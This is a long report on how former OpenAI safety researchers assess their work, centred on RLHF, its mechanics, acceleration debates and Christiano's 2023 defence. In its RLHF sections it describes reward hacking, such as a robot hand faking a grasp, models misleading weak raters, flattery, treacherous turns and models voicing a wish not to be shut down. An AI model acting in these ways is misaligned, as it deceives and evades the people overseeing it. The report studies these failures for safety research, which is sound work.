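# How former OpenAI safety researchers judge their own work there

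## OpenAI's safety teams and what there is to judge

OpenAI is the American AI company that makes ChatGPT. Its founders announced it in December 2015, and its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI able to do most of the work people do, benefits all of humanity. Almost from the start, the company has employed people to work on the risk that AGI could do enormous harm. Many have since left, and a fair number have publicly explained why and said what they think their work achieved and what damage it may have done.

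Former researchers' answers are hard to compare, partly because "safety at OpenAI" has meant at least half a dozen groups with different tasks. One method these groups developed also helped turn language models into products, so the people who developed it have to consider its possible harm as well as its benefit. A former employee may also call the company reckless without saying whether her own research was good.

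### The groups

Six groups matter most. Several of them existed side by side.

- The early safety team, from 2016. OpenAI hired Dario Amodei that year and introduced him as a main co-author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper on accidents in machine-learning systems. He led the team until 2018.
- Language-model alignment. Paul Christiano led alignment research from 2017 to 2021, according to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and ended up running the team that worked on aligning GPT-3, the large language model of 2020. In an interview with Daniel Filan he explained that an aligned AI is one that is "trying to do what you want it to do".
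- Policy research. Miles Brundage joined in 2018 and came to head this group, which studied the effects of language models on society and how governments might regulate them.
- Superalignment, July 2023 to May 2024. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, set out to learn within four years how to control systems much smarter than humans.
- Preparedness, from late 2023. Aleksander Madry, a professor at MIT, was its first head. OpenAI gave it the job of testing whether new models could help with cyberattacks, with mass-casualty weapons or with persuasion aimed at individuals, or could copy themselves and keep running unaided.
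- AGI Readiness, until October 2024. Brundage led this one too, and advised executives and the board on whether the company and the world were prepared for very capable AI.

A verdict on OpenAI's "safety team" needs a date, because someone who worked on Preparedness in early 2024 had a rather different job from someone who did so in 2026. OpenAI moved Madry to other work in July 2024, and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over Preparedness. By April 2025 Candela had stepped down as well, and a spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that several teams now shared the work and a staff committee handled governance. *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*, in The Decoder, records that the company filled the post of head of preparedness again in February 2026. That August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, which OpenAI denied.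 Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, notes that nobody disputes that separate senior people answer for biological risk and for cyber risk. The remaining disagreement is over whether that still amounts to a team.

People also moved between safety work and building more powerful models. The clearest example is Amodei, who directed research at the company after 2018 and led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3. When he left in December 2020, OpenAI (2020) thanked him for both models and made safety "a key part" of the new role of Mira Murati, who also ran research, products and partnerships.

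### How reinforcement learning from human feedback works

Most of the argument about harm concerns one technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF starts with a language model that has learned only to predict the next word in a large body of text. Such a model continues whatever text it receives. Given "What is the capital of Australia?", it may produce "Canberra", but it may just as well produce more quiz questions, because quiz questions on the web tend to come in lists.

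*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the method into three steps: collecting human feedback, fitting a reward model, and optimising the language model against it.

For the feedback, the language model produces two answers to the question about Australia. Answer A is "Canberra." Answer B is "What is the capital of New Zealand? What is the capital of Fiji?" A person reads both and picks A, without scoring them or writing an ideal answer. The company collects many such choices on many different questions.

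Engineers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It takes in a question and an answer and puts out a single number, the score. The rule that connects scores with choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. In the notation of *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), slightly simplified, with r(A) for the score of answer A, it runs:

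P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Only the gap between two answers' scores matters, because it gives the chance that a person picks one over the other. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), which made the method popular and had Christiano as first author, compares the scores to chess ratings, where the gap in Elo points between two players gives the chance that one beats the other.

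Suppose the untrained reward model scores both A and B at 0. The formula then gives A a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. The person chose A, so training adjusts the reward model to raise that probability. After many such adjustments, A might score 1.5 and B −0.5. The gap is now 2, and the formula gives 88 per cent. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the person's actual choice. Here it falls from 0.69 to 0.13. If the two scores were swapped, it would be 2.13, because this measure penalises confident mistakes heavily.

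The reward model can also score answers that no human has looked at, which makes the last step, reinforcement learning, possible. If the language model starts out answering like A 30 per cent of the time and like B 70 per cent of the time, its average score is 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.7 × (−0.5), or 0.10. Reinforcement learning changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more frequent. Once it answers like A 90 per cent of the time, the average is 1.30. Engineers usually subtract a penalty from the score when the model strays far from its starting point, because otherwise it can produce strange text that happens to score well.

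The main alternative is supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good answers and the model learns to imitate them. RLHF requires less of people, because recognising a good answer is often easier than writing one.

Its obvious weak point is that the reward model learns what people approve of, and people can approve of the wrong thing. If the example had a third answer, "Sydney, the seat of the federal government since 1901", a rater who knows little about Australia might well prefer it to a bare "Canberra", and training would then push the language model towards fluent but false answers. Getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend is called reward hacking. Casper and colleagues describe a robotic hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The people judging it saw only flat images, and it learned to place itself between the object and the viewer, so that it only appeared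 to grasp the object. They also cite an experiment in which human evaluators missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries, even with unlimited time.

In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Leike and Sutskever wrote that humans will not be able to supervise AI systems much smarter than themselves, and that methods such as RLHF therefore "will not scale to superintelligence". They proposed, among other things, scalable oversight, which lets people judge work they could not judge unaided, for instance by having other AI systems help check it. OpenAI promised the new team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then.

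So RLHF may greatly help sell chatbots without helping against the danger that worries its inventors most. Christiano argued in 2023 that this does not make it a mistake.

### Three things to weigh

When insiders look back on work of this kind they weigh three things, though few of them weigh all three at once.

The obvious measure is safety gained, or how much a piece of work lowers the chance or size of some harm. A test that finds a dangerous ability in a model before release would count, and so would a training method that later researchers build on.

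That has to be weighed against acceleration, which is how much sooner the work brings powerful AI, usually stated in days or weeks. RLHF is the obvious candidate for causing it, because people will pay for a model that answers the question about Australia instead of replying with more questions. Revenue and attention attract investment, which pays for larger models.

The legitimacy effect is the trust, recruits or political goodwill that a company gains because respected safety researchers work there. It doesn't depend on the content of their research and can occur even if they publish nothing. A young engineer with doubts about OpenAI might apply because someone she admires works there, and a legislator might conclude that the company can regulate itself.

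Measuring all three requires comparing what happened with what would have happened had the person not done the work. The difference is the counterfactual effect. Suppose a team publishes a method in January and a product based on it appears in June. Without the team, a rival laboratory would have found the same method in March, and the product would have appeared in August. The team brought the product forward by two months, but it is not responsible for everything the product led to.

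The same subtraction applies to the benefits. A researcher who excuses the harm by saying "someone else would have done it two months later" can claim only two months' worth of the good, unless she has reason to think the other person would have done it worse. For example, a rival might have developed the method purely as a product feature and never studied how it fails. But she needs to state this reason, and such claims are hard to check from outside.

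Most accounts of what safety work achieved leave out what would have happened without it. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, Miles Brundage credits his teams with starting OpenAI's external red teaming, in which outsiders probe a model for faults, and with driving its first several system cards, the safety reports published alongside its models. There is no reason to doubt this, but he does not discuss how long OpenAI would have gone without external red teaming or system cards if his teams had not done this work.

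The three quantities also have no common unit, so there is no agreed way to weigh two weeks of acceleration against a somewhat better method of oversight, let alone against an unknown number of recruits. Two former colleagues can therefore agree on every fact about a project and still disagree about whether it was worth doing.

### Three kinds of statement

Public statements by people who have left come in three kinds. Imagine a researcher who tested models for dangerous abilities and who has just resigned. She might say:

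- "My tests caught dangerous behaviour that the older tests missed."
- "The company releases its models before anyone has had time to read the results."
- "I left because I want to publish without asking for permission."

She judges her own research in the sentence about the tests and her employer in the sentence about releases, and she gives her reason for leaving in the sentence about publishing. None of these implies either of the others. Her tests could be excellent and still add almost no safety if the company ignored them, and a company could run its releases with great care even if her tests were worthless. She could also leave to publish freely, whatever she thinks of the tests or the releases.

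The distinction still applies to real statements, though they are less tidy. When asked in 2021 why he had left OpenAI, Christiano answered in *AMA* that he mostly wanted to do more conceptual and theoretical work on alignment. He was giving a reason for leaving, not making a confession about RLHF or attacking OpenAI. Brundage made all three kinds of statement in one post. He wrote that he wanted more independence, that his teams had done "really important work", and that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI. He also recommended working at OpenAI to most people who get the chance.

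The verdict on the employer is by far the easiest of the three to misread. It is usually evidence about management, but readers tend to take it as a finding about safety research because it makes the news and comes from someone with "safety" in their job title.

### Whose judgments count

This report covers people whose job at OpenAI was alignment, safety evaluation, safety reporting or readiness. That is a little wider than "AGI safety", which Fortune (2024) describes as the search for techniques to keep a future AGI from posing catastrophic danger. It includes David Robinson, for example, who did no alignment research but, as Mint's *Who is David Robinson* explains, worked on safety transparency and helped develop the system cards.

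This report excludes board members and product staff because they have no safety research of their own to judge. That rules out Murati, even though her job included safety from the end of 2020. Sutskever counts for the months he co-led Superalignment. Amodei counts for his time leading the early safety team, though he went on to lead the work on GPT-3. Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in 2026, but he counts because he used to lead alignment research.

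## 2017 to 2022: what the researchers expected, and the first to leave

Well before he joined OpenAI, Christiano had considered the objection that critics later raised against his research, that speeding up AI could do harm. When Open Philanthropy (2015), a grant-making organisation, asked him in May 2015 about the risks of AI, he said that faster progress might leave society less prepared for advanced AI. He also saw possible benefits, such as AI helping against other threats to humanity's survival, and was "highly uncertain" about the overall effect.

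### From backflips to InstructGPT

When Christiano started full-time at OpenAI in 2017, most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to thought that training AI on human judgments was too expensive to be practical. They therefore had little interest in the question he cared about, which was how such training might fail once the AI became smarter than its judges. He wanted to answer the boring objection about cost first. He considered using feedback generated by a program, but Amodei, his manager at the time, persuaded him that feedback from real people would be more compelling.

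This became the human-preferences paper of 2017. The reading list for the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (2017) describes it as a collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Leike, then at DeepMind, was one of the six authors. The experiments used Atari games and simulated robots. One robot, little more than a leg, learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons that a person made in less than an hour.

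Christiano wanted to move on to language at once. In mid-2017 Alec Radford, later the lead author of the GPT-2 paper, helped him build a prototype with an older kind of neural network, but the results weren't promising enough to justify a larger version. Christiano still planned to have RLHF working on language models by mid-2018, and he hoped for a first prototype of amplification by the end of that year. In amplification, a human judge uses several copies of the AI being trained as assistants, so the judge gets more capable as the AI does. He later estimated that both schedules were too optimistic by a factor of about two and a half.

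Geoffrey Irving, who joined in mid-2017, was even more convinced that language models were the right place to work. He wanted to begin with RLHF and go on to debate, in which AI systems argue with each other and a human decides who is right. He started a larger team in 2018. In its first result, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style, which took only 5,000 comparisons, and to summarise articles, which took 60,000. The summarising models learned to copy whole sentences from the article. The human labellers liked the results, but the researchers warned that the labellers may have been relying on simple rules of thumb. The team's first experiment with language had thus run into the obvious weakness of RLHF, which is that people can approve of the wrong thing.

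Irving then left for DeepMind and Christiano took over the team. Its next paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), by Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, had much better results. People preferred a fairly small model's summaries of Reddit posts to the human-written ones 61 per cent of the time when the model had been trained with human feedback. The figure was 43 per cent for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries. The method now seemed ready for use in products to Christiano, and some of his team began putting it into them. Ryan Lowe came to lead that effort, which split off into a separate team. Others continued with the original plan and tried tasks that human judges needed AI help to evaluate, such as summarising whole books.

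Lowe's team produced InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They started from three sizes of GPT-3, with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, the numbers that are adjusted in training. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to requests, many of which came from OpenAI's customers, and the models learned to imitate those answers. For the RLHF stage, the contractors ranked four to nine answers to each request from best to worst.

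The contractors preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT model to those of the full-sized GPT-3, which has more than a hundred times as many parameters. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they chose InstructGPT's answer about 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. Models trained only to imitate example answers ranked between GPT-3 and the finished InstructGPT. This result mattered in 2023, when people argued about whether RLHF had been necessary.

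For the largest InstructGPT model, all this took less than 2 per cent of the computation used to train GPT-3. Imitation took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning took 60, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's original training. One petaflop/s-day is the work a computer does in a day at a million billion operations per second.

Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for the time being, spending more on aligning existing models was a better investment than training larger ones, at least for the tasks that OpenAI's customers had. This encouraged alignment researchers, because developers are more likely to align their models if it is cheap and customers like the result. It was also very good for the business of selling access to GPT-3. But the results are weak evidence about safety, because they measure which answers people liked, and RLHF was supposed to be a first step towards supervising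 systems whose answers people can't judge.

### Why safety researchers wanted larger models

Christiano gave his reasons for working at a place like OpenAI in a long interview in 2018, while he was still there. He said safety researchers had to find out how to build aligned AI and make sure that whoever built very powerful AI used that knowledge. They could do the research at any organisation with reasonably good machine learning, but he saw only one practical way to get it used, which was for people who had made alignment their career to help build the powerful systems. They could join a company that might succeed, without having to guess the winner far in advance, and concentrate their efforts as the time came closer.

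By that standard, Christiano's years at OpenAI should be judged partly on whether alignment researchers changed how the company built its models, not only on whether they wrote good papers. He also cautioned that people who care about alignment should start new AI projects only if they have a strong reason to. He thought that having more developers would make it harder for them to reach agreements, though he didn't think this was a huge deal.

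The safety researchers did a lot of work on building larger models. In *Building Anthropic*, a filmed conversation among its co-founders that Anthropic released in 2024, Amodei said that RLHF was "the whole reason for scaling these models up", because the models of the time weren't smart enough for it. Co-founder Chris Olah added that the scaling work was done partly within the safety team that Amodei had started at OpenAI. The team thought that forecasting AI progress would help get safety taken seriously, and Amodei agreed. The founders also recalled a common fear at the time that AI might become very powerful without understanding human values. Language models seemed promising because a system that learns from human writing has to pick up a lot of what people leave unsaid.

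The RLHF explanation fits what happened in 2017, when Christiano and Radford tried a small language model and gave up on it. But it can't be "the whole reason", because Olah gave a different one in the same conversation. Amodei had also told Fortune (2023) that he and a group of colleagues believed, more strongly than most people at OpenAI, that models would keep improving almost without end with more computing power. In *Improving AI*, an interview published by the investment firm a16z, he recalled being surprised that GPT-3 could write simple Python programs, which convinced him that larger models would become good at reasoning. People who expect larger models to work that well have plenty of reasons to build one. And OpenAI was developing GPT-2 alongside Irving's project, so it would probably have had bigger language models soon even if nobody there had cared about human feedback.

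Another argument for moving quickly was fairly common at OpenAI in its early days. If AI research goes slowly while computer chips keep getting cheaper, whoever eventually tries to build very large models can scale up abruptly, and the world gets less warning. This is usually called a hardware overhang. Christiano discussed it in 2022 in the comments on Jacob Hilton's *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*. Looking back, he thought the effect was real, and that avoiding it was worth more than all the extra safety research that slower progress would have allowed in those years. But he did not conclude that acceleration had been good, because he thought other downsides were larger still, such as the safety field having less time to grow. Overall, he thought OpenAI had sped up AI meaningfully and had not adequately considered the downsides.

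In 2023 he wrote that the big argument for negative impact came from "safety-motivated folk being involved in training language models, not the RLHF stuff". He considered RLHF itself a minor factor, and guessed that his own work on it and on early language models had brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

If Amodei is right about why his team wanted larger models, however, some of the acceleration that GPT-3 caused would count against the RLHF programme. This would be true even if RLHF made little difference to any product, because the team built the model partly because it wanted to use the technique. How much to count depends on when other people at OpenAI, or at Google, would have built something similar, and what Amodei has said about his motives doesn't settle that.

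Another problem with scaling up for the sake of safety research is that it has no obvious stopping point. Christiano had expected debate and related methods to become interesting with Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3. He later said he had been off by about two orders of magnitude. A researcher whose method doesn't work yet will often have an honest reason to want a model a hundred times larger, and if the method doesn't work on that model either, the same reason applies again.

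### The departures of 2020 and 2021

After Amodei left in December 2020, he, his sister Daniela and several colleagues from OpenAI founded Anthropic, which also builds large language models. They have explained the decision several times, in different tones.

Amodei told Fortune that the group believed in scaling but thought it was not enough, because more computing power alone doesn't teach a model what its values should be. In the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, the founders gave little sign that there had been a quarrel. They presented the company as a chance to bring former colleagues together for a "focused research bet" on AI that people can steer, understand and rely on.

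The founders spoke more bluntly in a conversation that Anthropic filmed. One said that they could not have kept doing their work where they were. Another remembered looking at GPT-3 in 2020 and feeling that if they didn't act together soon, they would pass a point of no return and lose any ability to change their environment. Several spoke of a duty. One complained that unless you set up the company yourself, you end up with the same people, attitudes and mistakes that had put them off the technology business.

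One of the founders was reluctant to leave, having gone to OpenAI because it was a nonprofit where they could concentrate on safety. This founder doubted that more AI laboratories would be good for the world, much as Christiano had in 2018, and argued for a long time that the group should set up a nonprofit that did only safety research. By their own account, they changed their mind by being honest about the practical constraints. Elsewhere in the conversation, another founder mentioned the most obvious constraint, that AI research had come to need a lot of capital.

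In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Amodei said the disagreement was over how to do things like selling models and partnering with Microsoft. He denied that the group left because OpenAI had started doing either, and pointed out that he had helped to commercialise GPT-3 himself.

The founders' statements are about OpenAI and why they left it, and include almost no criticism of their own research. They did not regret their part in GPT-3 and said they still believed in combining safety work with larger models, the belief on which they built Anthropic. They were also speaking as owners of a competitor, some of them years later, and they named hardly any OpenAI decision that they had opposed. Christiano, who did not help found Anthropic, was more specific in a 2022 comment. He wrote that plenty of safety-focused staff had pushed back against decisions that sped up AI, and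 that this was ultimately connected with many of the departures, "though not directly my own".

He left more quietly, at the start of 2021, and said that year that he had done so to return to theory. He then worked at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, where he looked for ways to align future systems. Leike took over the team.

The people who had developed RLHF for language models did not go to Anthropic as a group. According to Hilton, the main alignment team had seven members at the time of the split. By August 2022, four were still at OpenAI and none were at Anthropic. The split did more damage to OpenAI's work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Olah had led that work, and most of it stopped after he left. A commenter on Hilton's post objected that the alignment team figures were true but misleading, because many people who had joined OpenAI out of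 concern about safety worked in other roles, including engineering. As the commenter understood it, these people had strong disagreements with the leadership, mostly about safety. Hilton agreed that his figure did not give the complete picture and added a note saying so.

### Jacob Hilton's defence of OpenAI

Hilton was a researcher at OpenAI when he wrote *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out. Altman and Murati reviewed a draft, and Leike and other colleagues gave feedback, but Hilton said the views were his own.

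He estimated that OpenAI had about 100 researchers working on making models more capable, 30 on alignment and 15 on policy. He thought the company should do more alignment research, because additional alignment research would on average do society significantly more good than the same amount of additional capabilities research. If he had to choose between speeding up and slowing down OpenAI's capabilities research, he guessed he would slow it down, though he was very unsure. He also believed that the releases of GPT-3 and the service that gave customers access to it had drawn much more attention to large language models and created "somewhat of a competitive spirit". He thought OpenAI had not predicted this and that it would have been difficult to predict.

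Hilton still called OpenAI a great place to work on reducing existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or something comparably final. He believed that its leaders understood the danger and cared about it. This is the most favourable verdict on OpenAI from these years, but in a note of March 2026 Hilton wrote that he no longer held many of the opinions in the post. He also warned readers that OpenAI and its leaders had a strong tendency to make misleading statements.

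Some readers had been unimpressed from the start. One replied with a parody in which an employee of the tobacco company Philip Morris clears up misconceptions about his employer. Another complained that basically nobody held three of the five misconceptions. For example, critics claimed that OpenAI was making a race worse, not that it was unaware of the danger. A commenter also pointed out that some former employees had signed non-disparagement agreements, promises not to criticise the company, so the people who knew most might be missing from the discussion.

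Part of the thread concerned WebGPT, a 2021 project led by Hilton in which a version of GPT-3 learned to answer questions by searching the web, following links and quoting what it found. Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum LessWrong, called it one of the most harmful projects OpenAI had worked on, based on what people should have expected beforehand. He saw no obvious connection with safety, and described the project as approximately "reinforcement learning on the internet". He feared that others would follow OpenAI in connecting AI systems to the web and training them to act there, and that such systems would be both more profitable and harder to align, though he didn't think WebGPT itself was dangerous. He guessed that the average OpenAI researcher had done about ten times as much to bring powerful AI closer as researchers at rivals such as DeepMind.

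Hilton replied that he had started the project to explore truthfulness and scalable oversight. A person who can't tell whether an answer is true may still be able to check it if the model supplies its sources. Hilton had earlier written that the concern about giving AI access to the internet deserved to be taken seriously but rested on a weak argument. He reasoned that more capable systems need less access to do damage, so restrictions would have to be extreme to achieve much, and they would get in the way of research.

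Habryka thought this was the attitude that might get everyone killed. A company that claims to lead on safety ought to pay for safety measures even when they are expensive.

Christiano sided with Hilton. He thought almost all acceleration came from products that bring in money, hype and investment, or from training more powerful models, rather than from research projects like WebGPT. He also preferred less intelligent models that can do useful things to more intelligent models whose actions are restricted, because he thought most of the danger came from intelligence that humans can't understand. He had taken part in informal discussions of the risk and had considered the argument against the project very weak. He believed the project probably wouldn't have gone ahead if the argument had been strong. But he said he was afraid that OpenAI was fairly likely to do risky things in other cases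 where there were quite good arguments against them.

Habryka also counted InstructGPT as almost entirely capabilities research, done mainly to make OpenAI's product more useful. When another commenter pointed out that several of its authors plainly cared about safety, he conceded that guessing at motives was "iffy". He was also surprised to learn how much safety concerns had driven WebGPT. But he maintained that he had usually predicted OpenAI's behaviour better by assuming that its staff wanted to do impressive things, sometimes with a thin layer of safety on top. He and the commenter were partly answering different questions. Good intentions help predict what a researcher will do next, which is why Habryka asked about them, but they don't reduce the acceleration that a finished project has caused.

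The best evidence on acceleration in the thread came from a commenter who pointed out that Facebook's AI researchers had published a paper on language models with access to a search engine six months before WebGPT appeared. The idea was already public, so WebGPT's counterfactual effect must be smaller than Habryka's description suggests, although OpenAI's example may well have attracted more imitators than Facebook's.

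## Paul Christiano's 2023 defence of his RLHF research

In January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT came out, Christiano published *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He explained why he had worked on RLHF from 2017 to 2020 and said he still stood behind those reasons. Unlike the Anthropic founders, who had mostly talked about why they left OpenAI, he wrote about his own research and hardly mentioned the company.

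Christiano was answering critics who also worked on AI safety. Some argued that RLHF had made AI profitable and so sped up the development of dangerous systems. He guessed that the speedup was a few days. Other objections, if correct, would make RLHF poor safety research even if it had not sped up AI at all.

### Starting from human judgment

The post begins with views Christiano had held since 2015. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI was to train it to act in ways that humans would rate highly. The humans, perhaps with help from other AI systems, would rate its actions by how much they expected to like the consequences. The alternatives he had in mind included writing human values as a formula and defining in general terms what it means for an AI to have little impact on the world.

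Old thought experiments about AI show why it looked easier to judge an AI's behaviour than to define its goal. TIME, introducing an interview with Christiano in 2023, recalls King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and lost his food and his daughter. In the modern version, someone tells an AI to produce as many paper clips as possible, and it turns everything on Earth into paper clips, including people. With RLHF, people don't have to state the goal, only say whether the AI did what they wanted. TIME goes too far in concluding that alignment researchers no longer worry about Midas, because reward hacking is a version of the same problem.

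Christiano did not expect the simple method to be enough, and thought it might be completely unworkable. It is hard to judge the consequences of an action, especially one that a cleverer system proposes. An AI might also make a treacherous turn, behaving well until it is strong enough to take control and then doing so too quickly for anyone to correct it. People who grade its behaviour during training cannot easily tell how likely this is.

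He was unsure whether these problems would become fatal before or after AI had transformed society, including alignment research. His argument rests mostly on the point that many of the proposed solutions still train an AI on human judgments and only try to improve those judgments. Such solutions require somebody to show first that training on judgments works at all, but RLHF was a detour if the problems need a quite different solution.

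### What the research was good for

Most fields progress by solving a real problem, seeing what goes wrong next and then working on that. Before anyone had applied RLHF to language models, a researcher studying how an AI might deceive its judges had to propose a fix for a failure nobody had yet observed, in a method that wasn't in use. Christiano thought this would convince few people, particularly while models were misbehaving in many duller ways, such as GPT-3 answering a question with more questions. He told TIME that there had been little experimental research on alignment, and that at OpenAI he could help it get started and do "some very basic stuff that really should happen".

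Building the system also tests people's theories about it. Christiano saw "real, huge uncertainties" about how RLHF would eventually fail, and thought the safety community took weak arguments too seriously. He added that much of the older alignment research is needed only if learning from human judgments takes far too many of them. The early experiments are good evidence on this, because training the robot to backflip and GPT-2 to write stories took so few comparisons. Once researchers knew that, they could worry less about the number of judgments and more about failures that extra judgments wouldn't fix. This is probably the best-supported benefit he claimed, because the results had been in doubt and changed which problems looked important.

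RLHF also shares many of its techniques with more ambitious methods, such as debate and recursive reward modelling. In the latter, AI assistants trained on easier tasks help people judge harder ones. Both methods have to learn a reward from a judge whose time is expensive. Christiano thought both might plausibly align systems somewhat more capable than humans. Others in the field supported the research for a related reason, that cleverer methods need to be compared with ordinary human feedback. They also wanted to draw AI laboratories away from rewards that a program can calculate, such as points in a game.

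This benefit depends on timing, and Christiano conceded that debate and decomposition, which splits a hard question into easier ones, needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected. Most of the follow-up methods didn't work very well even on GPT-3. So the argument against his impact that he found most compelling was that "you could have just waited until people would do it anyway", and in the meantime worked on approaches better suited to small models.

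Christiano had always expected somebody to develop RLHF eventually, so by his own account he can claim only the value of having it earlier, and perhaps in a cleaner and more flexible form than the first commercial version would have had. If the next methods couldn't use it for several years, having it earlier was worth less than he had hoped. Such a delay doesn't similarly reduce the value of his team's experience or of the results on how many judgments are needed.

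Christiano put some weight on that experience. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who is much more pessimistic than Christiano, often dismissed alignment plans as "too complicated to work in practice". Christiano replied that some of these plans were not much more complex than RLHF with AI assistants for the human raters, and that engineers can build complicated things in small steps. He thought this skill would help even if the final method looked nothing like RLHF. He thought the alternative was an alignment community that deliberately avoided anything useful and might do no engineering at all. That is unfair to some of his critics. Interpretability research, which Olah led at OpenAI, also takes a lot of engineering, and a researcher could choose it because it does less to improve a product.

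Christiano's defence depends little on RLHF making chatbots behave better. He thought RLHF was valuable for fixing the basic faults of models that had only learned to predict text. But in a footnote added much later, he said that people overestimate how much RLHF changes models' behaviour compared with the training they would otherwise have had. If he is right, most of the safety benefit must come from later research that RLHF made easier.

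### Whether RLHF hides problems

RLHF trains a model to avoid behaviour that looks bad to a human judge, but some bad behaviour looks fine. Critics therefore feared that it would remove visible misbehaviour without fixing the cause. After RLHF, a model will probably stop answering the question about Australia's capital with more quiz questions, but it may keep giving wrong answers that many raters can't recognise. Researchers then have less misbehaviour to study, and the company believes it is safer than it is.

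Christiano answered that researchers can still train models without RLHF. They can also deliberately use a weak judge and have a stronger judge check the results. For example, students could rate a model's answers about chemistry, and the model would learn to give answers that students rate highly. Professional chemists would then mark the same answers. If the students' ratings rise during training while the chemists' marks fall, the model is learning to mislead the students, which is the failure that the critics worry about. Researchers need RLHF or something like it to produce this failure in the experiment, because a model that only continues text is not trained to earn high ratings.

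This is a good reply for research, but it works only where a stronger judge exists. If a system knew more chemistry than any human, nobody could mark its answers the way the chemists do in this example.

It also doesn't describe how companies normally check their models. As Casper and colleagues pointed out in a survey later in 2023, developers usually test a reward model indirectly, by training a language model against it and asking people to rate the results. Because the training and the test both rely on human approval, whatever fooled the raters the first time will tend to fool them again. The survey cites research in which people overlooked security holes in code written with AI assistance.

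The same survey contains some evidence for Christiano's side. By 2023, people had caught models trained with RLHF revealing private information, inventing facts, flattering users and expressing a wish not to be shut down. Users had also found many ways around the restrictions that companies had trained into the models. RLHF hadn't made these models look flawless. But the survey could list only failures that people had noticed, so it can't show how many others they missed.

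Christiano responded separately to the worry about false security. He argued that a company facing a problem RLHF can fix will start using RLHF, and that without RLHF it would find some cruder fix. He thought his critics were far too optimistic in supposing that superficial problems push people to find deep solutions.

Christiano is probably right about companies, but critics can accept this and still object. If a company blocks a list of forbidden words, users will quickly find ways around it, and everyone will know that the fix is poor. RLHF works better, so people trust it more, and the failures that remain are disproportionately ones that raters can't see. Whether this leaves a company worse off depends on whether it looks for those failures with better judges than it used in training. Christiano showed that RLHF makes such a search possible, but not how often companies would carry it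 out.

### Whether imitation would have been safer

A model that only predicts text or imitates good examples hasn't been trained to win people's approval. Some safety researchers therefore preferred to give such a model little further training and to get useful work out of it by prompting, for example by giving it the opening of a careful scientific paper to complete.

One commenter on Christiano's post explained the appeal of using a text predictor without RLHF. Its output stays fairly close to what people actually write, so one has some idea what to expect. RLHF, in this view, changes the model in ways that are hard to foresee. Training it to be less toxic, for instance, may also change things that seem unrelated. The commenter also suspected that RLHF makes a model better at playing characters with goals, who tend to want to stay alive. Another commenter added that a text predictor might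 portray a hostile character without itself working against its users, while a model with biases from fine-tuning might actually work against them.

Christiano thought the fair comparison was between two equally useful models. On that comparison, he believed the objection was probably false, though he was uncertain and suspected the differences were small. A plain text predictor is safe partly because it doesn't do much. To get more out of it, people might ask it which action would lead to some desired result, which he considered far less safe than having a model imitate human demonstrations. He described part of the case for text prediction as "kind of magical thinking". But he agreed that RLHF carries a danger of its own, because a model trained this way will probably try to produce whatever people rate highly, which in an extreme case could include output that drives them insane.

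Some of the critics' evidence turned out to have little to do with RLHF. A well-known essay had described "mode collapse", in which a model keeps giving almost the same answer. A commenter pointed out that the essay was about text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model trained on good human-written examples, without RLHF. Critics had also cited Anthropic tests in which RLHF models expressed a desire for self-preservation. Another commenter replied that large models without RLHF had shown much the same tendencies in those tests. A third thought that imitating only a model's best answers would favour characters with goals about as much as RLHF does, because such characters are good at being useful.

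Casper and colleagues were somewhat more critical of RLHF. They reported that reinforcement learning does make a model's answers less varied, and that it had harmed GPT-4's calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. But they didn't think less variety was always bad. For example, a model that is 90 per cent sure the answer to a question is yes could reply "yes" nine times out of ten and "no" the tenth time, or it could reply "probably" every time, which is less varied but more helpful. They also found that models tell people what they want to hear even before RLHF, and that RLHF had not fixed this and sometimes made it worse. They thought it was unclear how much of the problem RLHF causes.

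The evidence available in 2023 therefore didn't show whether imitation or RLHF was safer at the same level of usefulness, and Christiano had claimed only that RLHF was probably safer. He also argued that, whichever is safer, if RLHF carries special risks, it is better to understand them than to hope that nobody will ever think of using it, a hope he called "unrealistic and deeply unstable". That is a strong reason to study RLHF but a weaker reason to make it work well enough for products, which his team at OpenAI had also done.

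### Whether the whole approach can work

Some critics thought that no amount of improvement would make training on human judgments safe for very powerful AI. If so, RLHF is a first step in the wrong direction. Worse, its encouraging results obscure something researchers ought to agree on. Christiano accepted that this would be a powerful argument if its premise were true, because most of the benefits he claimed would then not be real.

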